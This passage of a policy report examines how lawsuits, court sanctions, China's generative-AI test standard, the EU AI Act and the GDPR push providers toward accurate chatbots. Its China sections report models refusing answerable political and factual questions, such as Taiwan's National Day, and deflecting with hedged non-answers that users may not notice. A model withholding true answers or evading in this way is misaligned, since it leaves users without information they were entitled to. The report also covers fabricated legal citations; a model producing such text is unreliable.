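Losing this cover would matter little to Google, which can pay its own damages. A small company that runs a chatbot for estate agents might have to buy special insurance or give up the product. Some insurers offer such policies. The start-up Armilla launched one through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that covers losses if an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. This gives the customer a reason to maintain the system's accuracy but not to improve it.

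Most of these responses dealt with a particular person or product. Corrected answers count as improvement, name filters as abstention and the removal of Gemma from AI Studio as withdrawal. None of the companies published figures showing that a lawsuit had led it to reduce hallucinations in general. Lawsuits may still have had that effect, but it would be hard to isolate because the companies were already trying to make their models more accurate for commercial reasons.

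### Errors that harm nobody in particular

An AI Overview might tell homeowners that a solar subsidy ends in June when it really ends in March. Thousands could miss the deadline, but defamation law would not help them because the error damages nobody's reputation.

A user who follows bad advice may be able to sue under other laws, but only if they suffered a serious injury that can plausibly be linked to the chatbot's answer. For example, a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI over inaccurate medical advice that he says delayed his treatment, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

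Defamation suits add little to the average cost of a mistake, as a rough calculation shows. If Google lost ten cases a year and paid $24.7 million in each, the amount Wolf River claimed for 2024, the total would be $247 million a year. The earlier estimate of about seven million wrong AI Overviews an hour comes to roughly 61 billion a year. The table divides the $247 million both by all wrong Overviews and by only those that falsely accuse people or companies. It assumes that one wrong Overview in 10,000 makes such an accusation and that a right answer is worth one cent to Google.

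| | All wrong Overviews | False accusations only |
|---|---|---|
| Number per year | 61 billion | 6.1 million |
| Legal cost of each | 0.4 cents | $40 |
| Confidence needed before answering | 29% | over 99.9% |

Google can tell accusations from other claims fairly well, since a simple program can look for a name near words such as "fraud" or "assault". It would therefore make sense for Google to stay silent about almost all accusations and keep answering questions about subsidies as before, which would lower the share of wrong answers by a hundredth of one percent. If Google could not tell accusations from other claims, the lawsuits would give it a weak reason to be more careful about everything.

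Google would also withhold true accusations. People search for a company's name with the word "scam" to find out whether to trust it, and some companies are fraudulent. A model that avoided the subject would not invent accusations against honest businesses, but it would also stop warning people about dishonest ones. This loss would be smaller for AI Overviews than for a chatbot without search, because people could still read the ordinary search results.

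Lawsuits by identifiable victims could still reduce other errors if the cheapest way to prevent false accusations also prevented those errors. The Munich judges suggested one such method when they said Google could compare its overviews with the underlying pages. A program that did this would catch the false link to another company, and also the wrong subsidy deadline if the cited page gave the right one. Once Google had built it for accusations, using it for every answer would mainly take more computing power. Neither the Munich order nor American defamation law requires Google to check every answer this way.

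Negligence offers another route because it concerns how a company built and tested its system, not just one false statement. In *Walters*, the judge counted OpenAI's general work on hallucinations in its favour without requiring a particular error rate. A future plaintiff might show that a competitor's model made half as many false statements about people, or that the provider had rejected an effective checking tool because of its cost. Such evidence, which Walters did not bring, would put pressure on the provider's whole development process.

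## Court sanctions for invented legal citations

When a lawyer cites a court decision that a chatbot invented, the judge punishes the lawyer, whereas a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can try to sue the provider. Courts have dealt with more than 2,000 cases of invented citations. These cases offer some evidence on whether penalties for users reduce false statements, and whether they also put pressure on the companies that make the tools.

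### Why lawyers answer for what they file

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. His lawyers had limited access to federal decisions through their research subscription, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

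Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then copied the fake decision's text into their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts.

American lawyers have long had a duty to check what they file. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies that existing law supports it, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry. Professional rules also require lawyers to be competent, be honest with the court and supervise junior staff. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that software has no legal responsibility, so the person who signs remains responsible whatever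 tool wrote the draft.

Lawyers are not strictly liable for invented citations. Castel punished the lawyers mainly for what they did after the warnings, and in a later case, *United States v. Cohen*, the court imposed no sanction because it did not find bad faith.

Penalising users makes more sense for invented legal citations than it did for cellulosic fuel. Refiners could not easily make the fuel, but a lawyer with a case database can check in minutes whether a decision exists. Penalties on users should therefore be at least as likely to work for legal citations as anywhere else.

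### The growth in recorded cases

The programmer Willison (2025) had expected the story of Mata's lawyers to stop others from making the same mistake. It did not. The table follows the worldwide total in Charlotin's database, using counts from Willison, from Paoli (2025), in *LexisNexis exec says it's a matter of time*, from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), from Charlotin's own page, and from Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

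| Date of count | Cases | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 24 September 2025 | 376 | 2.1 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3.5 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 |

Of the 2,203 cases, 1,264 date from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. Yet *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin has found a decrease this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. The yearly totals have not decreased. Charlotin may have meant a decrease within 2026, which would fit the slightly slower growth since May, though that growth reflects when he added cases, not when judges decided them.

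Charlotin's database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out invented material that courts missed. In 933 of the cases, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. This error is harder to catch because looking up the authority only shows that it exists.

### Fines and new rules

Sanctions vary widely. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write checking procedures for her firm, but did not fine her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026) reported that a California lawyer had to pay $1,001 at around the same time. In December 2025 a federal judge in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in fines and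 fees, according to the ABA Journal.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed slightly higher sanctions in March 2026. *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports a total of $116,315, with two lawyers owing $45,000 each and $26,315 jointly in legal fees. Canadian penalties have been lower. According to an expert cited by Law Times (2026), one lawyer's C$31,150 penalty was the highest in the country.

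Judges tend to punish lawyers more harshly for making many errors or giving evasive explanations, but they also disagree about when to impose a penalty. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, only reminded one lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of bad citations and wanted a penalty.

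Courts have also begun to state the duty to check citations explicitly. On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, published a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, judges can respond to a violation by ignoring the argument, striking the document, deciding the appeal or imposing a fine. Henderson calls the rule unprecedented.

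Several states have also adopted or are considering rules that make the person who files a document, not the AI provider, responsible for verifying its citations. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Connecticut's judges adopted a similar requirement, backed by sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed such rules, and a Pennsylvania committee is considering one (Couloumbis, 2026, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*).

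### Whether the sanctions failed to deter

The number of recorded cases is the product of three things:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with a false citation that nobody removes × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Sanctions mainly affect the share of AI-drafted filings that contain an uncorrected false citation. If AI drafting grew tenfold and sanctions halved that share, recorded cases would still rise fivefold. A rise in recorded cases therefore doesn't by itself show that the sanctions failed.

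ChatGPT's rate of false citations has fallen since Mata's lawyers used it, though not steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, from late 2023 to late 2025, on the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The study counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to a different case. About 25% of citations were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

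GPT-5.1's rate of false citations was much higher than GPT-4o's but only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, so error rates do not explain why there are so many more cases than in 2023, though they may explain some of the growth after 2024. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

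Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* acknowledges that its findings cover only free or low-cost models. OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

Rising use of AI is probably the main cause of the growth, but nobody knows how many filings people draft with it. Better detection must also have contributed. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and both Westlaw and Lexis label decisions that discuss invented citations. Counts of known cases also differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 in the United States, while Lexis had labelled 889 and Westlaw 797.

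People without lawyers accounted for about 60% of those 1,058 cases. That is a large share, since roughly two-thirds of the cases came from federal courts, where only 27% of civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had a self-represented party on either side (Lou and Shin, 2026, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*). They have no law licence to lose, many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and most cannot afford the databases that would reveal it. Fining a lawyer in another state is therefore unlikely to change what they do.

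Lawyers should be easier to deter, but fines alone give them only a modest incentive to check citations. Suppose a lawyer files that ten-citation brief without checking it, and the citations are false at GPT-5.1's error rate. If courts catch one in ten briefs that contain a false citation and fine the lawyer $5,000 each time, the expected fine is about $245, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Public embarrassment and the risk of professional discipline probably deter lawyers more.

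Some lawyers have cited invented cases again even after a warning. One in Alabama promised a court not to repeat the offense and then did, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher*, in which a lawyer who kept filing false citations argued that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. The judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost because of the lawyer's conduct.

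These stories show that sanctions do not deter everyone, but lawyers who checked their citations because they feared sanctions do not appear in the database. The slower growth since May 2026 could mean that sanctions are starting to work, but better models could also explain it.

### Tests of legal research tools

Lawyers can also reduce their risk by buying a specialised tool. Most of these tools use retrieval. They search a collection of legal documents and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Four studies have tested such tools or the general models that compete with them.

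| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, in 2024 | Hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries |
| Das and colleagues | Eight retrieval systems built by researchers, using GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral; published August 2026 | At least one hallucinated claim in 8% to 48% of answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight default ChatGPT models, late 2023 to late 2025 | About 1% to 25% of citations false |
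| Demir | Six general models, mostly small and cheap, in October 2026 | A wrong choice in 38% to 86% of questions with no right option |

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the first study, is the only one that covers the commercial products. The researchers registered their plan before running the tests, so they could not choose questions or scoring afterwards to suit a conclusion. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. This definition is much broader than counting invented cases, so the hallucination rates of 17% to 33% do not mean that these tools were worse than ChatGPT.

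*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested legal RAG systems on 317 questions about European data-protection law and a national civil code. On the data-protection questions, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 31% to 20% when the system searched by keyword, but raised it from 20% to 36% when the system searched by meaning. GPT-5 made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to get one wrong.

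Their figures should be read with some caution. For several systems, they report a higher share of answers with a claim the evidence contradicted than with any hallucinated claim, which should be impossible under their definitions.

Demir tested whether models abstain when they should. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (the legal points that courts decided) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir removed the right holding, so the correct answer was "none". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a holding in 38% of these questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%, and the much older GPT-4o-mini in 86%. These models ran with little reasoning, and stronger models might do better.

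Demir also tried decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding 30% of the time and abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but the share that a person would have to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is a good trade for lawyers because they have to read the case anyway.

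None of the 2026 studies repeated the Stanford test on the commercial tools, so they can't show whether Lexis and Westlaw have become more accurate since 2024.

### Pressure on the companies that sell the tools

Some of the pressure on lawyers has reached vendors through bad publicity. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name the product they blame. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that one lawyer said a vendor had described its safeguards against hallucination in training sessions. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer $4,000 over eight fake citations, even though they came from a product described as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's' *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*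 (2026).

Vendors have toned down their advertising. In 2023 Lexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That promise was narrower than it sounded, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the point. According to beSpacific's summary, Charlotin compared vendors' past and present claims and found that most had overpromised and later retreated, at least implicitly. Thomson Reuters, in *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom*, now claims "over 95% accuracy and traceability" for professional tools built on databases such as its own Westlaw. That is still hard to reconcile with the Stanford results, unless the tools have improved greatly or the company measures accuracy differently.

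The sanctions also help vendors sell their products. In *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, LexisNexis uses the Oregon penalty to warn lawyers about general-purpose chatbots.

Citation checking has improved too. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a warning symbol for decisions that mention suspected fake cases, and it planned to explain what was wrong with each one. This keeps fake cases from spreading through the database, but it does not make the AI's answers more accurate.

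Automatic checkers could help lawyers more, and Charlotin has built one, but they still raise many false alarms. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5, found 84% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs. Judging from its overall score, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. It also had trouble with information in paywalled legal databases, a particular problem for people without lawyers.

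A sanctioned lawyer might try to recover the money from the vendor. Restrepo and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether makers of legal AI are liable for defective research. A contract could settle this by making the vendor pay part of any fine or guarantee a maximum error rate. Such contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how often firms have won such terms. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told the legal technology reporter Lerner that law firms should use their buying power to make vendors publish test results. Demir's results suggest asking for both how often a model gives a wrong citation when nothing fits and how often it abstains needlessly, because a vendor could easily improve one rate by letting the other get worse.

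## China's pass rates for generative AI

China already sets numerical pass rates for what generative AI systems write, and in practice providers have to meet them before offering a chatbot to the public. The government first proposed requiring everything a chatbot generated to be true. The pass rates it later adopted mostly concern politics and other prohibited content, so a chatbot could get many facts wrong and still pass.

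### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Article 4 states that "Content generated through the use of generative AI shall be true and accurate," in the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Providers would also have had to ensure that their training data was accurate. If a chatbot broke the rules, its provider would have had three months to retrain it or otherwise prevent a repeat. Serious cases would have carried a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000) and suspension of the service.

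Taken literally, the draft required an error rate of zero, which no language model could meet. It also did not define "true". In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Kimball Chen asked whether an incomplete answer would count as untrue, since an omission can mislead as badly as a false statement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out that the requirement made sense for text but not for images.

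The final version appeared that July and took effect on 15 August 2023. *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation reproduced by AGORA, requires providers to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, "to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content". The CAC softened the duty on training data in the same way and dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines. A provider can now comply with the rule even if its chatbot makes mistakes, much as an American credit bureau can comply with the law despite issuing a false report if its procedures were reasonable.

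The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the draft's demand for truth and accuracy "effectively impossible". Chinese scholars published proposals for softening the draft, and Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The CAC stopped demanding guaranteed truth after three months, before any company had to attempt it, while California's regulator took more than five years to drop its early quotas for electric cars.

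### How the test works

The July measures contain no pass rate. A technical committee linked to the CAC set one in February 2024 in TC260-003, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with the same main thresholds, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

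According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the provider writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The model then answers a random sample from each bank.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each sample |
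| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The software check uses keyword lists or classification models, which are programs that sort text into categories. TC260-003 required a separate sample of 1,000 for each of these two methods.

A provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject, because the bank of questions the model should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The 5% limit therefore restricts how often a model can decline to answer, which a simple accuracy threshold doesn't do.

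Suppose a provider tests a chatbot that has a filter to block forbidden questions. The provider first sets the filter to be cautious, then loosens it, and finally retrains it to recognise forbidden questions better.

| | Cautious filter | Loose filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 940 of 1,000 | 915 of 1,000 | 935 of 1,000 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 930 of 1,000 | 905 of 1,000 | 925 of 1,000 |
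| Forbidden questions refused | 294 of 300 (98%) | 279 of 300 (93%) | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| Legitimate questions refused | 27 of 300 (9%) | 9 of 300 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Result | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Loosening the filter makes the model refuse fewer forbidden questions as well as fewer permitted ones, so the original filter may have no setting that satisfies both limits. If it has none, the provider has to make the filter better at telling forbidden questions from permitted ones, but the model can pass without learning any new facts.

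The samples are small enough for luck to affect whether a model passes. A model that refuses 94% of forbidden questions on average has about a 28% chance of passing this part by refusing at least 285 in a sample of 300. If its provider could draw three separate samples and report the best, that chance would exceed 60%.

### How little of the test concerns facts

An appendix to the standard lists the 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation.

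The categories can be very broad. The China Media Project asked Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. It notes that sample test questions classify such efforts under "undermining national unity".

Only the last two risks directly concern the quality of answers: content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", and content that has no gross error but cannot help the user. The appendix applies both to services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information, so it is unclear how much they matter for a general chatbot.

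The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other risks. A bank of 2,000 questions could therefore contain only 20 on inaccuracy, or 1%. Getting all of them wrong would lower a chatbot's pass rate by about one percentage point.

Some other risks also involve falsehood. The political list includes "false and harmful information", and the list of personal rights includes damage to someone's reputation and damage to their honour. If a provider used the minimum number of questions for each, these three risks and inaccuracy would make up 110 of the 2,000 questions. A chatbot could fail all 110 and still score about 94.5% if its other answers were acceptable. A provider could include more such questions, since the required minimums add up to only 1,130, but the standard doesn't require this.

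Accuracy has no pass rate of its own. The standard requires "technical measures" to reduce errors, and an assessor checks the provider's documents to confirm that the measures exist. The limit on training data largely leaves out accuracy too. Providers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", but the standard defines this mainly by the 29 risks, which do not include inaccuracy, so a website full of wrong dates could still be used for training.

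When people label training examples to teach a model particular tasks, providers must check a sample from every batch and have the whole batch relabelled if they find inaccurate content. This is probably the most useful requirement for accuracy and could plausibly reduce errors, though the standard doesn't set a sample size or a tolerable error rate.

On some subjects, the test probably makes models less truthful. An accurate account of the army's suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests could count as harming the national image, while refusing to answer would be safe. CSET's note on an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, describes the draft's main purpose as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

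### Who runs the test

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are not formally required to follow. But the 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion, which include most public chatbots. TC260-003 called for providers to assess themselves against its thresholds and submit the report with their filing. The 2025 standard also supports the filing process. Its 90% pass rate is in the main text, while its limits on refusals are in an appendix marked "for reference", so a provider might be able to justify another method for measuring refusals. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies are competing hard and updating their models quickly.

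Under TC260-003, a provider could run the assessment itself or hire another organisation. A provider that ran its own needed at least three senior people to sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The authorities then tested the model too. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes this stage based on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. It reports that providers gave provincial regulators test accounts, and that a model could go through several rounds of retraining before the CAC was satisfied. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing.

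Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration system or a licensing system. It seems closer to licensing, because regulators can keep a public service offline by withholding acceptance. The lawyers also said that the procedures kept changing, so they may be different now.

The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know the failure rate. A provider that fails can adjust its model and try again. In July 2024, an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, that officials came to its office for the audit. The company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers for advice, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is one anonymous account, but it fits what the lawyers described.

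Companies can prepare far more than the published minimums require. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. By late 2025, specialised agencies were helping companies prepare, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later Journal article. The summary describes a 2,000-question exam, but the standard requires the provider to write a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Such help could produce models that handle the expected questions better than similar ones from real users, though paying for it is not cheating in the way that Volkswagen cheated.

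Most serious providers seem to pass the test eventually. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, for a total of 748. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026). Local regulators had separately registered another 955 applications that run on an already filed model. The test has not stopped companies from releasing chatbots, but the published lists give no scores, so they cannot show whether the models are getting better.

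### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

In the best comparison of Chinese and foreign models, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Many of these questions probably belong in the bank of questions to refuse, so DeepSeek's figure does not mean that it would fail the 5% limit.

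Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which left out the key facts or got them wrong. The rate ranged from about 8% to 22% for Chinese models and from 6% to 10% for the others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Some of these answers may be ordinary hallucinations about people who rarely appear in censored training data. The scoring agreed with human judgments only 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but DeepSeek's 22% stands out.

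Weaker technology does not explain the whole gap. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused much less often and the gap with American models narrowed. The language of the question also made less difference than the developer's country. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model based on a version released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least. That is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, but ChatGLM's origins in academic research could also explain it. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the differences.

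A limit on refusals can also miss evasive answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models answering political questions in Chinese often pointed users to official channels or hedged heavily without openly refusing. These deflections made up 23% of the answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The standard does not define a refusal, so a provider could meet the 5% limit by training its model to give evasive answers. Users would learn no more than from a refusal and might not notice that the model had avoided the question.

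The restrictions affect simple facts as well as opinions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused to say what happened at Tiananmen Square. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-question benchmark on Taiwan. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an error even when asked for the date of Taiwan's National Day, which is not politically disputed the way Taiwan's status as a country is. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored zero in Chinese, although it is more capable than the earlier DeepSeek Chat, which scored five.

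*InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factually grounded statements critical of China to try to separate political filtering from the filtering of falsehoods. Ten of the 19 models tested treated these statements much like any other political topic. But it attributed part of the reluctance of two Chinese developers' models to political censorship.

None of these studies links the standard to better accuracy. They mostly test models on politics, where the rules give providers a reason to make their models withhold true answers. Finding an effect on ordinary facts would require comparing Chinese and foreign models from before and after February 2024 on subjects such as medicine or geography. Any effect would probably be small, because Chinese providers already compete on accuracy, and perhaps only 1% of the questions in the official test concern inaccuracy.

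## Accuracy duties without a number in Europe and the United States

China sets pass rates for chatbots, though few of the test questions concern facts. The European Union requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from some AI systems, and the US government requires the models it buys to be truthful, but neither gives a figure. Providers, regulators and judges have to work out what these words mean, and they have settled very little.

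### The AI Act's "appropriate" level

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to the Commission's *Recital 74* page.

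That last phrase makes the duty much less demanding than a technology-forcing standard. A system only has to roughly match good existing systems, so if the best products all get 10% of cases wrong, a 10% error rate is probably lawful. The required accuracy should at least rise as the technology improves.

Most chatbots fall outside Article 15 because they are not classified as high-risk. The high-risk list covers uses such as biometrics, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk because people ask it about their pensions. The same software can also be classified differently depending on its intended users. A legal research tool intended for judges is generally high-risk, but one intended for lawyers is not, even though it is lawyers who file invented citations.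 Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess serious risks, but these duties do not set a level of factual accuracy.

The duty has also not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says lawmakers rushed to pass it before the August date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

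Once Article 15 applies, the declared accuracy figure will probably be the easiest evidence of a breach. Suppose a company sells software that summarises job applications and declares that 96% of its statements are correct. If a regulator checks 1,000 statements and finds 900 correct, the product falls short of the declaration. If the company had declared 88%, the product would meet it, and the regulator would have to show that 88% was inappropriate by comparing the product with its rivals. Providers therefore partly set their own threshold, but they also have a reason not to set it low, because employers will prefer a product that declares 96%.

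The choice of metric matters as much as the number. Software that gets 96% of statements right produces summaries without mistakes only 44% of the time, if each summary contains 20 statements and errors are independent. Article 15 leaves the method of measurement to others and tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks (*Article 15*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). European standards bodies are also writing technical standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Article 15's terms on robustness and cybersecurity are also loose, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal shortcomings in those requirements in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

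### False statements as inaccurate personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to ordinary chatbots, but only to what they say about identifiable people. It covers a wrong date of birth, for example, but not a wrong subsidy deadline. Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

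Italy was the first to try to enforce this. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before the restriction would lift. One required OpenAI to provide, within 19 days, a tool through which people could have false statements about themselves corrected or, if current technology made correction impossible, have their data erased.

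The Garante ordered a correction that nobody knew how to guarantee, but it allowed an alternative. OpenAI replied on 28 April that it was still researching corrections and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through a form. ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI responded to such requests by trying to correct the error, for example by training the model further. If that didn't work, it filtered the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Filtering is again a form of abstention, and here the regulator had allowed for something like it in advance.

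OpenAI defended its record by pointing to its warnings to users and to a November 2023 study in which its models hallucinated less than those of its main competitors. It said no language model could be 100% accurate. It also told the Garante that it was working on accuracy because better answers would make ChatGPT more useful, not because people should rely on ChatGPT as an accurate source. A company under investigation has reasons to say this, but the statement fits the view that commercial pressure was already the main reason accuracy was improving.

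The Garante did not think warnings were enough. It followed a task force of European regulators, which had reasoned that users will probably take ChatGPT's answers as accurate despite any disclaimers. Telling users about the system's limits is useful but does not release the company from the duty of accuracy.

The Garante's case against OpenAI could have led to the first European ruling on whether hallucinations break the GDPR, but the Garante decided it could not give one. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become its recognised EU base on 15 February 2024, and under the GDPR a company with an EU base deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Garante classed the inaccuracy as a continuing problem and sent that part of the case to Ireland. It fined OpenAI €15 million for other violations, including the lack of a legal basis for training, poor information for the public and missing age checks.

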